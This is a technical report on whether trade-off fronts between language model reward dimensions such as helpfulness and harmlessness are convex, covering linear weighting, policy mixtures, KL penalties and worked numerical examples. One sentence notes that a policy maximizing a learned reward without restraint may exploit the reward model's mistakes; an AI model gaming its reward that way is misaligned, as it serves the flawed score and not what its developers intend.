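# Are the trade-off fronts between language model rewards convex? Theory, measurements and sources of error

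## What a trade-off front is, and why its convexity matters

A trade-off front, or Pareto front, is the set of attainable combinations of two or more qualities in which raising one quality any further means lowering another. In language model tuning, the competing qualities include helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity and humor. A model that refuses every doubtful request does well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness, and a model that answers everything does the opposite. Many compromises lie between these extremes, and the front contains only those where making the model more helpful would make it less harmless, and vice versa.

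Developers often choose a compromise by giving each quality a weight and tuning the model to maximize the weighted sum. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as widely used. If the front is convex, meaning that it bulges outward or runs straight, developers can reach any point on it by choosing suitable weights. A front with a dent contains compromises that no choice of weights will produce, however good the training, and some users may want those compromises.

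### From reward models to a front

The scores usually come from reward models. In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train a reward model on those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

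A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relates this number to human judgments through the usual Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point higher than B, people prefer A about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

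To tune for several qualities, called reward dimensions, developers train a separate reward model for each one. For example, one dataset that Zhou and colleagues used has separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness for each pair of answers. Two or three dimensions are typical, but *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used up to ten.

One response is weak evidence of how a model behaves, so researchers run the model on a set of prompts, score every response on every reward dimension, and average the scores for each dimension. With two reward dimensions, the two averages are the coordinates of a point on a plane, which represents the model. The literature calls such a model a policy because it assigns probabilities to possible responses. A specialist is a policy tuned on only one reward dimension.

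Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that maximizes the learned score without restraint may exploit them, which is the reason that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a KL penalty. The penalty is a charge for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward tuning. With two reward dimensions and weights w₁ and w₂, training maximizes

w₁ × (average reward 1) + w₂ × (average reward 2) − β × KL(tuned policy ‖ reference policy).

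The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures the statistical distance between the tuned policy and the reference policy. It is the average, over responses sampled from the tuned policy, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the tuned policy to its probability under the reference policy. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the reference policy and the less freedom it has to increase reward. Researchers usually plot the average rewards without the KL penalty, which can change the shape of the curve.

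One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward dimension and better on at least one (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). For example, a policy at (5, 7) dominates one at (5, 6), but neither (5, 7) nor (7, 5) dominates the other. The front is the set of attainable points that no other attainable point dominates.

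*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows the true front for a real language model, since better data, a better algorithm or better settings could push it outward. The paper therefore defines the front relative to a shared training procedure. Zhou and colleagues use a separate name, the empirical front, for the points that a method actually produces.

### Linear weights, supported points and dents

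Linear weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one. A supported point is a point on the front that maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of linear weights. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. As the line slides outward, toward higher rewards, the last attainable points it touches are the ones those weights select. Where the front has a dent, the line last touches the points on either side, so no linear weights select the points between them. *ParetoChat* (2026) states that supported points lie on the boundary of the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains every attainable point) and that a weighted sum may miss all the others.

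The terminology is not settled. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions of "supported". Weights of zero are one source of trouble. If all the weight is on the first reward, the points (10, 0) and (10, 3) tie, although (10, 3) dominates (10, 0). Bachtler allows zero weights but requires a supported point to be undominated, which rules out (10, 0). Hayes and colleagues use "convex hull" for the set of policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, whereas in geometry the term means the whole filled shape.

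The chord gap is how far a third point lies above or below the straight line between two measured points, in units of the second reward. It is positive when the point is above the line and negative when it is below, and a negative gap marks a dent in the front. Changing the units of the second reward changes the size of the gap but not its sign, and changing the units of the first reward does not change the gap.

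### A worked example

Suppose three policies are attainable, with average helpfulness and harmlessness of (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. The line between the two ends passes through (4, 6), which is 2 points above the middle policy, so the middle policy's chord gap is −2.

No weights select the middle policy. If w is the weight on helpfulness, the three weighted sums are 10(1 − w), 4 and 10w. At least one of the end policies always scores 5 or more, so the middle policy never has the highest sum. If the middle policy were at (6, 6) instead, its chord gap would be +2 and its weighted sum would always be 6, so it would be selected for every w between 0.4 and 0.6, including equal weights.

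| Average rewards | Sum at w = 0.2 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.8 | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (6, 6), replacing (4, 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Whether the dent at (4, 4) matters depends on the user's utility function, which turns a pair of rewards into one number for how satisfied the user is. If the function is a weighted sum, the dent doesn't matter, because the user would pick one of the ends anyway. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods with a market price, where it is right to add up price times quantity. But a user whose utility is the worse of the two scores gets 4 from the middle policy and 0 from either end. An operator who wants as much helpfulness as possible with harmlessness of at least 3 would also choose the middle policy.

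The linear-weight loss measures this as the best utility a user could get from all attainable points minus the best the same user could get from supported points alone. For the user who cares about the worse score, it is 4 − 0 = 4. This loss is similar to what Hayes and colleagues call maximal utility loss, which is the largest such shortfall across a class of users who must choose from a limited set of policies.

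A shallow dent can still cause a large loss. If the middle policy moves up to (4, 5.9), the chord gap shrinks to −0.1, which would be invisible on most plots. Still, no weights select that policy, and the user who cares about the worse score still loses 4 because the nearest supported points are far away. If there were supported points close by on either side, the same dent would cause almost no loss.

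The result of a convexity test also depends on which line a point is measured against. Suppose the points are (0, 10), (4, 7), (8, 6) and (10, 0). The point (4, 7) is 1 above the line between the two ends, so it would pass a test against the specialists alone. But the line from (0, 10) to (8, 6) goes through (4, 8), so (4, 7) lies in a dent. A point exactly on a line, such as (5, 5) between (0, 10) and (10, 0), is supported only in a weak sense, because equal weights give all three points the same weighted sum, which therefore doesn't determine which of them training should return.

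Even where the front is convex, weights are an awkward way to choose a policy. Kim and colleagues imagine a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets behavior they didn't intend. In the example with (6, 6), those weights select (10, 0), a policy that scores zero on harmlessness. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, study the related problem that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points, which cluster in some parts of the front and leave long gaps in others. A gap in a plot is therefore not enough to show that the front has a dent there.

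The example makes two simplifications. It leaves out a policy that flips a coin to choose between the two ends, which averages (5, 5) and so beats (4, 4) on both rewards. It also applies the user's utility to averages, while some users care about each response. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who can be late on some days if the employer is flexible and the average is good, but for whom the average doesn't matter if the employer fines every late arrival.

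### Signs, words and areas

In this report, higher is always better, and a convex front bulges outward, up and to the right. Jiang and colleagues minimize their objectives, as does Bachtler, so in their plots the best values are at the lower left and a convex front bulges that way. The word "concave" causes more confusion. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) uses "concave regions" to mean dents in the front, where it says weighted sums cannot find solutions. In mathematics, however, a front that bulges outward is the graph of a concave function when one reward is plotted against the other, and the region under the graph is convex.

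Many papers reduce a front to one number, most often the hypervolume, which is measured from a reference point that is worse than everything on the front. With two rewards, each measured point forms a rectangle with the reference point at the opposite corner, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover together. With three rewards, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. A larger hypervolume is normally better. Rame and colleagues instead report the area over the curve, up to an ideal point, so lower is better. On one summarization task, they report 0.367 for merged models and 0.340 for separately trained ones, so the separately trained models are slightly ahead. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses both hypervolume, where higher is better, and distance from a reference front, where lower is better, in the same evaluation.

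Hypervolume is of little use for judging a front's shape. With the reference point at (0, 0), the dented set (0, 10), (4, 4), (10, 0) has a hypervolume of 16, and so does the set (0, 5), (4, 4), (5, 0), whose middle point is 3 above the line between the other two. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Adding (4, 4) to the dented set's two end points raises the hypervolume from 0 to 16 when the reference point is (0, 0), but from 300 to 316, about 5 percent, when it is (−10, −10). Hayes and colleagues add that hypervolume has no clear relation to what users gain. In their example of a dam that must supply water without flooding, one round of training almost doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30 percent.

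### Three separate questions

Claims about convex fronts tend to run together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Is the best attainable front convex?
2. Is the front that a given method produces convex?
3. How much would a user lose from any dent?

A measured front can hide a dent in the attainable front or show one that isn't there. Suppose that a researcher trains one policy for each of many weights, that every run finds the true maximum, and that the KL penalty is small enough to ignore. Every trained policy is then a supported point, so the measured front has no dents even if the attainable front does. In the first version of the example, the sweep would return (0, 10) and (10, 0) and miss (4, 4). If the sweep does show a dent, the likely cause is an error in training or measurement. For example, a run with equal weights that ended at (4, 4) would have missed the maximum,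 because its weighted sum is 4 and the other two points each give 5.

Zhong and colleagues report "convex fronts in accordance with the theory", but this observation describes the policies their method found and is weak evidence about policies it could not have found. Estimating the harm to users requires separate evidence, because the harm depends on what users want as well as on the spacing between supported points, and a plot of rewards shows only the spacing.

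The evidence includes proofs of what shape the attainable front must have under stated assumptions. Researchers have also measured fronts by training a separate model for each of a range of weights, or, with less compute, by merging specialist models or combining their predictions as the text is generated. Some have compared linear weights with objectives that can reach points inside a dent in the front. Repeated runs and larger samples show how much of a measured shape is noise. Other comparisons test whether the shape stays the same when a proxy reward, the reward model that guides training or scoring, is replaced by a gold reward, the better judge that it stands in for.

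## What theory predicts about the shape of the front

In the worked example, a policy that flips a coin between the two end models beat the point (4, 4). The same method works for any two models, so the front of average rewards has no dents if a language model can produce any probability distribution over responses.

### The coin-flip argument

Let model A have average rewards (a₁, a₂) and model B have (b₁, b₂). For each prompt, flip a coin that lands on A with probability p, and let the chosen model write the whole response. The probability of response y to prompt x is then

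p × A(y|x) + (1 − p) × B(y|x).

An average reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so mixing the probabilities mixes the average rewards in the same proportions. The new policy averages p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b₁ on the first reward and p·a₂ + (1 − p)·b₂ on the second. As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages move along the straight line from B to A. Every point on the line between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the attainable set is convex by definition. No point on the front can lie below such a line, because the point on the line directly above it would dominate it.

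A single language model can produce this mixture one token at a time, without storing the result of a coin toss. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the construction for sequential decisions in general. At each step, the mixture averages the two models' next-token probabilities, weighting each model in proportion to its coin probability times the probability that it would have written the text so far. For example, if the coin is fair and A opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the mixture opens with "Yes" half the time. After a "Yes", it gives A a weight of 0.9.

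Keeping the weights at one half for every token would give a different policy. Suppose A always writes "Yes, gladly" and B always writes "No, sorry", and each would write its usual second word whatever the first word was. The policy with constant weights would then write "Yes, sorry" a quarter of the time.

### From a convex set to linear weights

For any point R on the front, the region of points that are better than R on every reward contains no attainable point. This region and the attainable set are both convex, so a straight line through R separates them (with three or more rewards, a plane or hyperplane does). This is the supporting-hyperplane step. The slope of the line fixes a pair of weights for which no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than R.

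Neither weight can be negative. If the weight on the first reward were negative, the weighted sum would fall without limit as we moved right inside the better region, so the line would not separate the two sets. Dividing both weights by their total turns them into linear weights, so R is a supported point.

Grand-Clément also proves that, conversely, every policy that maximizes a weighted sum with all weights positive is on the front. Some fronts have end points that maximize the weighted sum only when a weight is zero. For example, on a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the point (1, 0) has the highest weighted sum only when all the weight is on the first reward.

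Linear weights also reach every point on a straight stretch, but all of these points tie for the best score under the same weights, as with the point (5, 5) earlier.

### Sequential decisions

Much of this theory comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy makes a series of choices and collects rewards. Many policies in that field choose each action from the current state alone, so they can't make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that for more than a decade researchers, including Hayes and colleagues in their guide, assumed that the set of rewards such policies can attain has an irregular shape.

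They prove that the front is convex when there are finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for less. One of their two proofs uses how often a policy takes each action in each state. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set. Memory isn't a problem for text generation, because the state consists of the prompt and everything written so far.

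*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps, the attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners (Proposition 4.1). It also proves that linear weights find every point on the front if policies may randomize, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state.

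Lu and colleagues' running example shows the difference. It has two states with two actions each, so there are four deterministic policies. The total rewards of these policies when starting from the first state are as follows.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Total rewards | Weights on reward 1 that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | (4, 8.5) | Below 1/6 |
| First | First | (6.5, 8) | Between 1/6 and 1/2 |
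| Second | Second | (10, 2.5) | None |
| Second | First | (12.5, 2) | Above 1/2 |

None of the four policies dominates another. The policy at (10, 2.5) lies 2 below the chord between its neighbors (a chord gap of −2), so it is not optimal for any weighting of the two rewards. If policies can randomize, mixing the two neighbors reaches (10, 4.5) and removes the dent in the front.

Randomized policies fill the straight segments between corners, but they are optimal only at the weights 1/6 and 1/2, where they tie with other policies. Lu and colleagues therefore consider it numerically impossible to find some of the policies that can, in theory, be found by choosing weights. To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness, such as entropy, which rounds off the corners. Each set of weights then has one best policy, and a small change in the weights changes that policy only slightly.

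Jiang and colleagues show that if each objective is a reward minus a KL penalty, each set of linear weights has exactly one solution, and together these solutions cover the whole front. This is the front between the penalized rewards, not between the rewards alone.

### Panacea's theorem and the KL term

Zhong and colleagues prove a version for language models. Their method, Panacea, trains a single model that takes the linear weights, which they call a preference vector, as an input. It inserts the weights into low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. Their Theorem 4.1 states that Panacea recovers the entire front under two assumptions:

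1. For any preference vector, the model's policy can bring the corresponding combined objective to its maximum value.
2. For a specific preference vector, the policies that the model can represent include all categorical distributions over responses, that is, every possible list of response probabilities.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix C, relies on the coin flip. According to a lemma there, a mixture of two policies scores exactly the weighted average of their scores. The lemma covers three training objectives: reward minus a KL penalty, the log-probability of example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

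The equality holds for average reward but not for the KL term. The lemma uses the average of the two policies' penalties. The mixture's actual penalty depends on its blended probabilities and is never larger than that average. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, policy A always gives one, and policy B always gives the other. A and B each have a KL distance of ln 2, about 0.69, from the reference policy. A fair coin flip between A and B reproduces the reference policy, so the mixture's distance is zero.

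The lemma should therefore state that the mixture scores at least the average. This weaker claim is enough to prove the theorem, because no point on the front can lie below the line between two policies if their mixtures lie on or above it. The same correction works for the log-probability of example responses.

DPO needs a different fix. Its objective increases as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's grows under the tuned model, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 1, the objective is the logarithm of the preferred response's share of the pair's total probability.

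Suppose model A gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9% and the rejected one 0.1%, so the preferred response has a 0.9 share of their combined probability. Model B gives them 10% and 90%, a share of 0.1. In an equal mixture of the two models, B's much larger probabilities dominate, and the share is only 0.108. The mixture's objective is −2.23, below the two models' average of −1.20. The conclusion still holds if one averages the models' log-probabilities instead and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one, because the DPO objective is a concave function of differences in log-probability. That policy has a share of 0.5 and an objective of −0.69.

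### One fixed answer per prompt

Developers can also run a model deterministically, for example by always taking the most likely next token. The model then gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so it can't randomize. But researchers average rewards over many prompts, and a deterministic model can still answer some prompts as A would and others as B would.

The Shapley–Folkman lemma implies that, with two rewards, a policy that randomizes on at most two prompts and gives fixed answers to the rest can match the average rewards of any randomized policy. Replacing the remaining randomized answers with fixed ones shifts the average by at most 2D/N, where N is the number of prompts and D is the largest distance between the reward pairs of two answers to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts and D = 10, the shift is at most 0.02.

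Suppose every prompt has three possible answers, with rewards (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0). A policy on the front can use the middle answer on at most one prompt, because using it on two would earn a total of (8, 8), while using each extreme answer once would earn (10, 10). The middle answer's two rewards add up to 8, which is 2 less than on the line between the extremes, and averaging divides this shortfall by the number of prompts.

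| Number of prompts | Attainable points on the line between the ends | Deepest chord gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 11 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 101 | −0.02 |

The prompts in this case are identical, so the best answer to all of them switches from one extreme to the other at equal weights, and the ties remain. But real prompts differ. Suppose that refusing always gains one point of harmlessness, while answering gains between 0.1 and 10 points of helpfulness, depending on the prompt. As the weight on helpfulness rises, the best policy changes from refusing to answering on one prompt after another, so varying the weights produces many closely spaced points.

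This smoothing requires that the model's answer to each prompt can vary independently of its answers to the others. If a change that makes the model answer one prompt also makes it answer a thousand others, the effective number of prompts is much smaller.

### Limited capacity

No real model meets Panacea's second assumption, that the model can represent every distribution over responses. Storing a separate probability for every 100-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about 10⁴⁵⁰ numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters, by Zhong and colleagues' count. The convexity argument requires only that the model can match or beat mixtures of good policies, which is a much weaker condition. Zhong and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that adapters of rank 4 performed about as well as tuning all the parameters.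 This result is encouraging for single policies, but it doesn't test whether one adapter can match a mixture of two.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that a lack of capacity can make the front non-convex. The paper studies a linear network that performs several prediction tasks on the same input through a shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, and the front is a single point. With fewer units, the network must trade off performance between tasks. With a single unit, the attainable set is a union of curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where the surfaces meet.

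A three-task case shows how this happens. Suppose each task's score is the share of its predictable variation that the network captures, and the best predictions for each pair of tasks have a correlation of −0.25. A single hidden unit can capture about 0.36 of every task, and no other setting dominates this balanced solution. Its scores add up to 1.07, but a unit that captures nothing of one task can score (0.625, 0.625, 0), which adds up to 1.25. The balanced solution therefore doesn't maximize the sum with equal weights. It doesn't maximize the sum with unequal weights either. The tasks are interchangeable, so if it did for some unequal weights, it would also do so for the same weights in any other order, and therefore for their average, which is equal weights.

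For a single hidden unit, Hu and colleagues show that varying the weights reaches the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no pair is negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. It always holds for two tasks, so weights can miss part of the front only when there are at least three. The condition fails in the example above because reversing one task's predictions changes the sign of two correlations and leaves the third negative.

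They also tested the result on robot data, using one hidden unit to predict the torque of three arms. They fitted 100,000 models with random weights on the tasks, and the solutions gathered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges. Two algorithms designed to improve all the tasks at once found balanced solutions in the middle.

A front from a restricted class of models can have dents that the unrestricted front lacks, and this applies to language models too. The rest of the result doesn't carry over directly, because Hu and colleagues analyze only linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. Their tasks conflict only because the networks have limited capacity, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict over a single response however large the model is. Hu and colleagues' remedy is to choose between two trained networks at random,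 and Zhong and colleagues adapted a lemma of their own from the argument for this remedy.

Restricting the policy class does not always produce a dent. In an example from Grand-Clément, a policy has to perform well in two environments in which its two actions have opposite effects. Policies without memory can reach only the points on a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0). The curve bulges outward, passing through (0.67, 2.67), which is 1.33 above the line between its ends. Policies with memory reach (0.67, 3.33). The restriction lowers the reward at every balance between the two environments but leaves the front convex.

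### Merged models and failed training

Merging two models averages their parameters, not their response probabilities, so the coin-flip argument gives no guarantee for merged models. Suppose that three answers have rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), and that models A and B compute each answer's probability from raw scores called logits. A's logits are 10, −10 and 5, and B's are −10, 10 and 5, so A gives the first answer and B gives the second more than 99% of the time. The merged model has the averaged logits 0, 0 and 5, so about 99% of the time it gives the third answer, which earns no reward. A coin flip between A and B would earn almost (5, 5) on average.

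Panacea's first assumption, that training reaches the maximum, can also fail. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models on math problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine existing methods of combining objectives and one of their own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, nearly every method made answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak. With the same training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three qualities, but linear weighting was not one of them.

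Lu and Jiang explain the falls with a covariance rule. A small training step raises a reward if, among the responses the model currently produces, those that score well on that reward also tend to have a high weighted sum of rewards. Suppose that accuracy has a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of −0.3 with conciseness. With equal weights, the covariance of accuracy with the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so accuracy falls. The sign depends on the responses the model currently produces, and it can be negative even if much better policies exist that are both accurate and concise. Lu and Jiang also argue that training can stall when the model initially gives the best response very little probability.

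A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that training failed, since the reward weights may favor short answers enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. The paper's method, which raises the weight of a reward when its covariance drops too low, ended with an accuracy of 0.435, against 0.358 for linear weights. That could be a better policy or just a different compromise, and only comparing all three scores would show which. The contrast between the two base models is stronger evidence that the starting model and the training procedure affect where a run ends up. A run that stops short of its maximum can leave a false dent in the measured front.

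### Scores that are not averages over responses

The coin-flip argument also requires each score to be an average over responses. A win rate against a fixed opponent is such an average, but the 5th percentile of a safety score is not. If A always scores 10 and B always scores 0, a fair coin flip between them has a 5th percentile of 0 instead of the midpoint, 5.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't meet the condition either. Zhong and colleagues use this score for their DPO models. It measures how often a model favors the response that people preferred, relative to the reference policy. In the DPO example above, A ranks the pair correctly and B doesn't, so their accuracies average 0.5, but the fair mixture ranks the pair wrongly and scores 0. A mixture of two models can therefore fall below the line between them on a plot of accuracies. If a model could rank each pair independently, the front would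 still be nearly convex over many prompts, by the Shapley–Folkman lemma, but this again assumes ample capacity.

When scores are averages, a dent in a measured front comes from the method or the class of models used, not from a limit on what is attainable in principle. Anyone who has the two models on either side of the dent can serve them at random and get average rewards on the line between them. This requires keeping both models, and each response comes from one model or the other instead of being a compromise itself.

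## How the KL penalty changes the plotted curve

The coin-flip argument applies only to average rewards, but training also penalizes KL divergence. Plots usually leave this penalty out, so the plotted curve can be straight or even bend inward even if every run reaches its exact optimum. Two cases that can be solved by hand show how this happens.

### The exact optimum

If a model can represent any distribution over responses, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for weights w₁ and w₂ is

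π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of response y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the formula for a single reward in *Direct Preference Optimization* and credit it to earlier work. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same form with a weighted sum of objectives in the exponent. This reweighting is called exponential tilting.

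For any policy π, the penalized objective on a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_w). Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_w is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this identity to treat tuning as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior.

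With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in weighted reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e², or about 7.4. Halving β has the same effect as doubling both weights, so the size of the weights matters as well as their ratio.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the specialists are exact optima for the same β and reference policy, the optimum for any linear weights is proportional to the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. With equal weights, the optimum is found by multiplying the two probabilities of each response, taking the square root and rescaling. Choosing between the specialists by coin flip averages their probabilities instead, so it gives a different policy and different average rewards.

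Real training only approximates this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms optimize substitutes for the penalized objective. The derivations below therefore describe what a sweep would produce if training reached this solution exactly.

### Gaussian rewards give a straight line

Suppose that the two rewards of a response drawn from the reference policy follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix S, and measure both rewards from their averages under the reference policy. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, whose center has moved by S w/β. Written out, the average rewards of the tuned policy are

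- reward 1: (w₁ × variance of r₁ + w₂ × covariance)/β
- reward 2: (w₁ × covariance + w₂ × variance of r₂)/β.

Both expected rewards are linear in the weights, so as w₁ goes from 0 to 1 with w₂ = 1 − w₁, the point moves along an exactly straight line between the two specialists, whatever the rewards' variances and correlation. The line stays straight after averaging over many prompts, provided the rewards are Gaussian within each prompt.

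The KL distance from the reference policy equals the variance of the weighted reward divided by 2β², so it is not linear in the weights. A weighted sum of two conflicting rewards varies less than either reward alone. With unit variances, a correlation of −0.5 and β = 1, the specialists are at (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), each with a KL of 0.5. Equal weights give (0.25, 0.25) with a KL of 0.125, a quarter of each specialist's.

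The middle policy would do better if it had the same KL as the ends. Lowering its β from 1 to 0.5 raises its KL to 0.5 and moves it to (0.5, 0.5), where its chord gap is +0.5. Repeating this adjustment for every pair of weights gives the front at a KL of 0.5, which is an arc of the ellipse r₁² + r₁r₂ + r₂² = 0.75. The sweep at equal β is the straight line joining the ends of that arc.

The table gives half of each curve; the other half is its mirror image. In the column for weights of length one, β is still 1 and the ratio between the weights is the same, but the weights are rescaled so that their squares sum to one.

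| Weights before rescaling | Weights sum to one, β = 1 | KL | Weights of length one, β = 1 | KL | KL fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (1, −0.5) |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (0.625, −0.125) | 0.219 | (0.791, −0.158) | 0.35 | (0.945, −0.189) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 | (0.354, 0.354) | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The choice of weights alone can therefore change the shape of the plot. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) represents user preferences as vectors of length one, which lie on a circle when there are two rewards. The balanced vector is then (0.707, 0.707) instead of (0.5, 0.5), which has the same effect as dividing β by about 1.41 for balanced users and leaving it unchanged for users who want only one reward. In the Gaussian example, this raises the middle policy's chord gap from 0 to +0.21 with the same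 model, rewards and β. A sweep with weights on a circle will tend to look more convex than one whose weights sum to one, so comparing the two plots is weak evidence about which training method is better.

In a sweep at equal β, the balanced policy's KL falls relative to the specialists' as the rewards conflict more. If the rewards have unit variance and correlation ρ, and the weights sum to one, the balanced policy has (1 + ρ)/2 times the KL of the specialists. That is three quarters for a correlation of 0.5, half for uncorrelated rewards and a twentieth for a correlation of −0.9. An equal-β plot therefore understates what a balanced policy could achieve with the specialists' KL, especially when the rewards conflict strongly.

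If a reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy at a KL of K gains σ√(2K), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. No real reward distribution is exactly Gaussian, but this prediction has some experimental support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy can gain more than this when rewards are independent Gaussian draws. They also ran experiments on 1,000 prompts with 600 sampled responses each, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Their results closely fitted a law in which the gain grows with the square root of KL, up to a limit set by the amount of preference data (R² of 97% to 99%). Pushing KL past that limit can lower the gold reward. These experiments used one reward at a time, so they don't test whether two rewards are jointly Gaussian.

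### Three responses give a dent

In the second case, β is 0.5 and the reference policy assigns equal probability to three responses, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Shi and colleagues use the same three responses in a proof about merging model parameters.

With all the weight on the first reward, the formula multiplies the first response's probability by e² and leaves the other two unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, so the average rewards are (0.787, 0.107). With all the weight on the second reward, the average rewards are (0.107, 0.787). With equal weights, the first two responses each have a weighted reward of 0.5, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by e, about 2.7. After rescaling, each has a probability of 0.422, and the average rewards are (0.422, 0.422).

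The midpoint of the line between the specialists is (0.447, 0.447), so the balanced policy has a lower equal-weight average than either specialist and a chord gap of about −0.05. The gap comes from the worthless response, not from a fault in training. The balanced policy gives that response 15.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% for each specialist. Equal weights halve each good response's advantage over the worthless one, so the same β suppresses the worthless one less.

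The coin flip between the specialists can still reach the midpoint, but it has a higher KL. The last column of the table is the objective that training maximizes when the weights are equal.

| Policy | Average rewards | KL | Equal-weight reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (0.787, 0.107) | 0.433 | 0.230 |
| Optimum for equal weights | (0.422, 0.422) | 0.081 | 0.382 |
| Coin flip between specialists | (0.447, 0.447) | 0.140 | 0.377 |
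| First two responses, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.405 | 0.297 |

The coin flip's reward is 0.024 higher than the equal-weight optimum's, but its penalty is 0.029 higher, so it scores lower on the training objective. A reader who sees only the rewards would think that training had missed a better policy.

The dent appears at every β, not just 0.5. In this example, the two average rewards add up to one minus the probability of the worthless response. That probability is 1/(e^(1/β) + 2) for a specialist and 1/(2e^(1/(2β)) + 1) for the balanced policy. The first denominator is larger by (e^(1/(2β)) − 1)², which is positive for every β, so the balanced policy always gives the worthless response more often and lies below the line. The dent is deepest, at about 0.056, when β is near 0.36, and it shrinks toward zero as β becomes very large or very small.

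Averaging over more prompts doesn't shrink this dent either, although it does shrink a deterministic model's dents. A thousand prompts with the same three possible responses would give the same averages as one prompt, and therefore the same dent.

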